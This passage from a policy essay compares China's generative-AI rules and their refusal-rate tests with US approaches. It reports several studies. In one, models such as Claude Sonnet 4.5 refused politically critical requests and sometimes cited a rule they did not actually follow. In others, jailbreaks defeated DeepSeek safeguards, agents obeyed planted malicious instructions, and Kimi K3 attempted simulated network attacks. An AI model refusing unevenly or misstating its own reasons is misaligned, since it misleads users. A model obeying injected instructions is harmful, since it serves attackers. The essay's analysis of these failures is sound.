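The Pentagon was entitled to buy from someone else, but the designation also penalized the company in its business with other customers. The appeals court's reasoning could apply to almost any developer, because every company that updates its model after a sale can influence the model, and developers need that ability to fix dangerous faults. SB 53 relies on developers setting safety limits and sticking to them. A developer that sells to the Pentagon now has to consider whether it could lose other customers,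 as well as the contract, by keeping such a limit.

Civilian agencies may ask for similar terms. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates many federal contracts, proposed a clause that would require neutrality and ban refusals based only on a vendor's own policies. Under that draft, the developer in the example above couldn't decline a federal employee's pathogen question solely because answering would violate its acceptable-use policy.

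## What China's combined rules show

China regulates political content, accuracy and technical danger under a single system led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the agency that censors its internet. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and regulators apply it to criticism of the Communist Party as well as to content that gets people hurt. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, translated a draft standard on training data, *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, and notes that the draft's definition of safety includes physical safety, disinformation and attacks on Party rule.

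China is therefore a useful example of a government that combines the aims. The one large difference is that it wants chatbots to take its side on some subjects rather than stay neutral.

### The 2023 measures

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on August 15, 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Companies that provide these services must:

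- uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and keep out banned content, which includes incitement to subvert the state, harm to the nation's image, terrorism, obscenity, and "fake and harmful information"
- prevent discrimination by ethnicity, faith, sex, age, health and several other traits
- respect intellectual property and other people's health, reputation and privacy
- take effective steps to make answers more accurate and reliable

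A service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people must also undergo a security assessment and register its algorithms with the government. In practice, this requirement covers nearly every general-purpose chatbot, and companies register before they launch.

A company that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. It must also act against users who break the law with its chatbot, and report them. Penalties range from warnings to suspension of the service, or prosecution if the conduct is a crime.

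The measures exempt models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the mainland public. The exemption makes sense for censorship, because a model the public can't use doesn't influence public opinion. It makes less sense for catastrophic risk, since a model could escape its developer's control or help an employee attack a computer network before any public release. California's SB 53 at least requires large developers to send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

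### What the national standard tests

The details are in the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 1, 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu helped to draft it, and so did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. It is formally a recommended standard, but its stated purposes include supporting registration. It lists 31 risks in five groups, and its appendix suggests a minimum number of test questions for each risk:

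| Group | Risks | Examples | Questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist core values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, false and harmful information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | 20 |
| Other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health | 20 |
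| Sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | Grossly inaccurate answers, useless answers | 20 |

The company builds three banks of questions and updates them at least once a month. The main bank has at least 2,000 questions. The other two have at least 500 each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. Testers draw samples from the banks and apply these pass marks:

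- At least 90 percent of the answers to the main questions must be free of all 31 risks.
- The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse.
- It may refuse no more than 5 percent of the questions it should answer.

The standard requires the 90 percent mark, while the two refusal rates come from the appendix, which is for reference. With the suggested minimum sample of 300 questions from each refusal bank, a model passes if it refuses at least 285 questions from the first bank and at most 15 from the second.

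The questions a chatbot should answer include ones about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". So a company can't comply by making its chatbot refuse all political questions. The chatbot has to discuss the political system without saying anything on the banned list, which presumably means giving answers that officials like. SB 53 has no comparable limit on over-refusal, and users who ask harmless questions would probably welcome one.

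### How accuracy and weapons fare in the same test

The standard is much looser about accuracy than about political content. Companies must make answers conform better to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", which can differ from the facts when mainstream opinion is wrong. The suggested test checks only whether a company has technical measures for this. Outside sensitive services such as medical information, ordinary factual errors don't count against the 90 percent unless they fall under another listed risk, such as false and harmful information or defamation.

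Weapons get even less attention. Instructions for a nerve agent could count as promoting terrorism or endangering national security, but the list has no separate entry for biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. An earlier version by TC260, the committee that also prepared the 2025 standard, did cover these risks. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) told companies to be careful with AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. It set no tests for these risks, and the 2025 standard omits the clause from its requirements and risk list.

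The scoring is also poorly suited to rare disasters. Suppose a company's main bank has 2,000 questions, 50 of them about terrorism, and its should-refuse bank has 500, 20 of them about terrorism. A chatbot that fails every terrorism question and handles all the others correctly would score 97.5 percent on the first bank and 96 percent on the second, so it would normally pass both tests. Averaging is reasonable for insults or copyright, where each extra failure does a bit more harm, but it is a bad way to check whether a chatbot will help with a weapon, because one failure might be enough to cause a disaster.

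### How Chinese models answer political questions

Like DeepSeek's models, Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot, repeats Party narratives. CAISI, which has since changed its name, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, found that the model's answers in Chinese agreed with an average of about 26 percent of the Party's talking points, similar to the share for the most censored Chinese model it had tested. In English the share was 7 percent, so an American who tried the model in English could easily miss most of the censorship.

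American models have a milder version of the same problem. In a study published in *Nature* in May 2026, researchers at American universities asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. According to *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, ChatGPT answered in English that China isn't generally considered one, and in Chinese that it depends on how you define democracy. The researchers attributed such differences to government-influenced training text, but found no evidence that any government had set out to change chatbots' answers.

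### When Western models won't criticize foreign leaders

That story was mainly about *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a July 2026 study by the Oversight Board, a panel of experts that reviews Meta's content decisions. Meta funds the board through an independent trust, and one of the ten models in the study was Meta's.

In March 2026 the researchers put seven requests to models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Two requests were for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three were for a yes-or-no opinion, and two were for content that justified or joked about violence. Each concerned a leader, office or institution in one of ten places, five that actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). The researchers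 wrote in English from an internet address in Australia, repeated each request five times and collected 13,524 responses.

On average, the models refused 34 percent of requests for critical material about the restrictive countries and 14 percent about the permissive ones. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the researchers estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive countries, with a wide margin of error of 2.8 to 27 times. For other requests, refusal rates hardly differed between the two groups of countries. The models declined to give an opinion 41 percent of the time for both, and refused more than 90 percent of requests involving violence.

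Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 59 percent of the requests for critical material about restrictive countries and 16 percent about permissive ones. It wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III, but none against Xi Jinping, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or the king of Thailand. It sometimes explained that it couldn't criticize any political leader, a rule it clearly wasn't following. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused 30 percent for restrictive countries and none for permissive ones. Grok 4 Fast refused none for either group, so a developer can avoid the difference. (The report's text and one of its tables disagree about several other models, so the averages are safer to rely on.)

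The Oversight Board fears that chatbots are spreading the effects of censorship laws to countries where criticism is legal. Its results are consistent with this, but they have at least two other possible explanations.

One possible explanation for the refusals is that they were meant to protect the user. The flyer request mentioned a protest in the country, so a model could reasonably assume that someone would hand out the flyer in Bangkok or Riyadh and might go to prison for it. Nearly all the models refused flyers more often than limericks, which fits this explanation. When they advised against protesting in restrictive countries, 57 percent of their responses mentioned "risk", compared with 12 percent for permissive countries.

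The other is that models avoid subjects that look sensitive. Taiwan protects free speech, yet requests about it had the fifth-highest refusal rate among the ten places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 percent of the requests about Taiwan and 7.5 percent of those about the other permissive countries. The difference might come from text about China's claim to the island, since Taiwanese law can't explain it.

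DeepSeek's models seem biased toward China's leaders and institutions. All 60 opinions that DeepSeek-V3 gave about them were favorable. DeepSeek-R1's opinions were favorable 84 percent of the time for China but only 2 percent for Turkey, so it wasn't just favorable to governments in general.

The Associated Press was still seeking responses from several of the companies when the study came out. In *Chilling Political Dissent*, Calvert (2026) calls the problem the study found "different yet real", in contrast to the FTC's proposal on hidden steering, which he considers speculative. American purchasing rules address a small part of the problem by letting agencies ask vendors about changes they made to satisfy another government. But if a model's caution came from its training text, the vendor would have no such change to report.

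### How Chinese models handle dangerous requests

Strict control of content doesn't seem to make models safer in general, since Chinese models mostly haven't been hard to misuse. A DeepSeek model answered nearly all malicious requests in CAISI's 2025 jailbreak test. CAISI also found that agents built on that model were 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on.

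CAISI belongs to a government that wants American AI to win, but independent researchers got a similar result with a later model. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every dangerous request they made directly, but its safeguards failed almost completely when they tried to bypass them.

That is roughly what one would expect from the national standard. Its suggested test of a model's output counts refusals and bad answers but doesn't call for attempts to break the safeguards. DeepSeek-V4-Pro could do very well on such a test.

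Other recent models have had mixed results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that publicly known attacks never hijacked the model, and that it refused most malicious hacking requests even with a jailbreak. But it didn't refuse any of CAISI's ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks either. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders.

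In China, strict content control has mostly coincided with weak protection against deliberate misuse, but censorship doesn't necessarily cause the weakness. Z.ai and DeepSeek work under the same content rules, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 still resisted attacks better than other Chinese models. How much a company spends on safeguards may matter more.

The comparison with American models is also a bit unfair. For the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights on its own servers, without any filters the companies add to their own services, while the American models kept their public safeguards. But Struppek and his colleagues used DeepSeek's official developer interface, and its safeguards still failed. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its refusals, whichever country the model comes from.

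### The turn toward frontier risk

Chinese companies and officials have begun to take these dangers more seriously. In August 2026, Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking ability, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* adds that the company limited the most sensitive features to vetted security partners. This resembles what Anthropic did with Mythos and goes beyond anything on the standard's list of risks.

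Officials had already written about loss of control and the misuse of AI for weapons in a September 2025 revision of China's AI Safety Governance Framework. But the framework is only guidance, and the national standard's list of risks has no separate entry for either danger.

China could turn this guidance into tests faster than a country starting from nothing. Its companies already register their chatbots, test them and update their test questions every month, so regulators could add questions about weapons quickly. But if they only added weapons to the list as a 32nd risk, a chatbot could fail every question about weapons and still pass overall. A separate pass mark for weapons would prevent that.

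### How far the comparison goes

A Chinese company cannot realistically ask an independent court to strike down the content rules. Chinese newspapers can't campaign against them, and no opposition party can promise to repeal them. In the United States, xAI sued over Colorado's law before it took effect, and dozens of groups and state officials criticized the FTC's proposal within weeks. These checks make it much less likely that an American safety agency would become a censor, though a determined administration could still do harm before a court stopped it.

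Rules can combine the aims and still put catastrophes first. Europe's AI Act also defines risk broadly, but its code of practice gives priority to catastrophes and mass manipulation. China's rules prioritize political content because the Party wants them to. A democracy could more easily copy the scoring mistake than that priority, since an agency in any political system can average unlike harms into one number.
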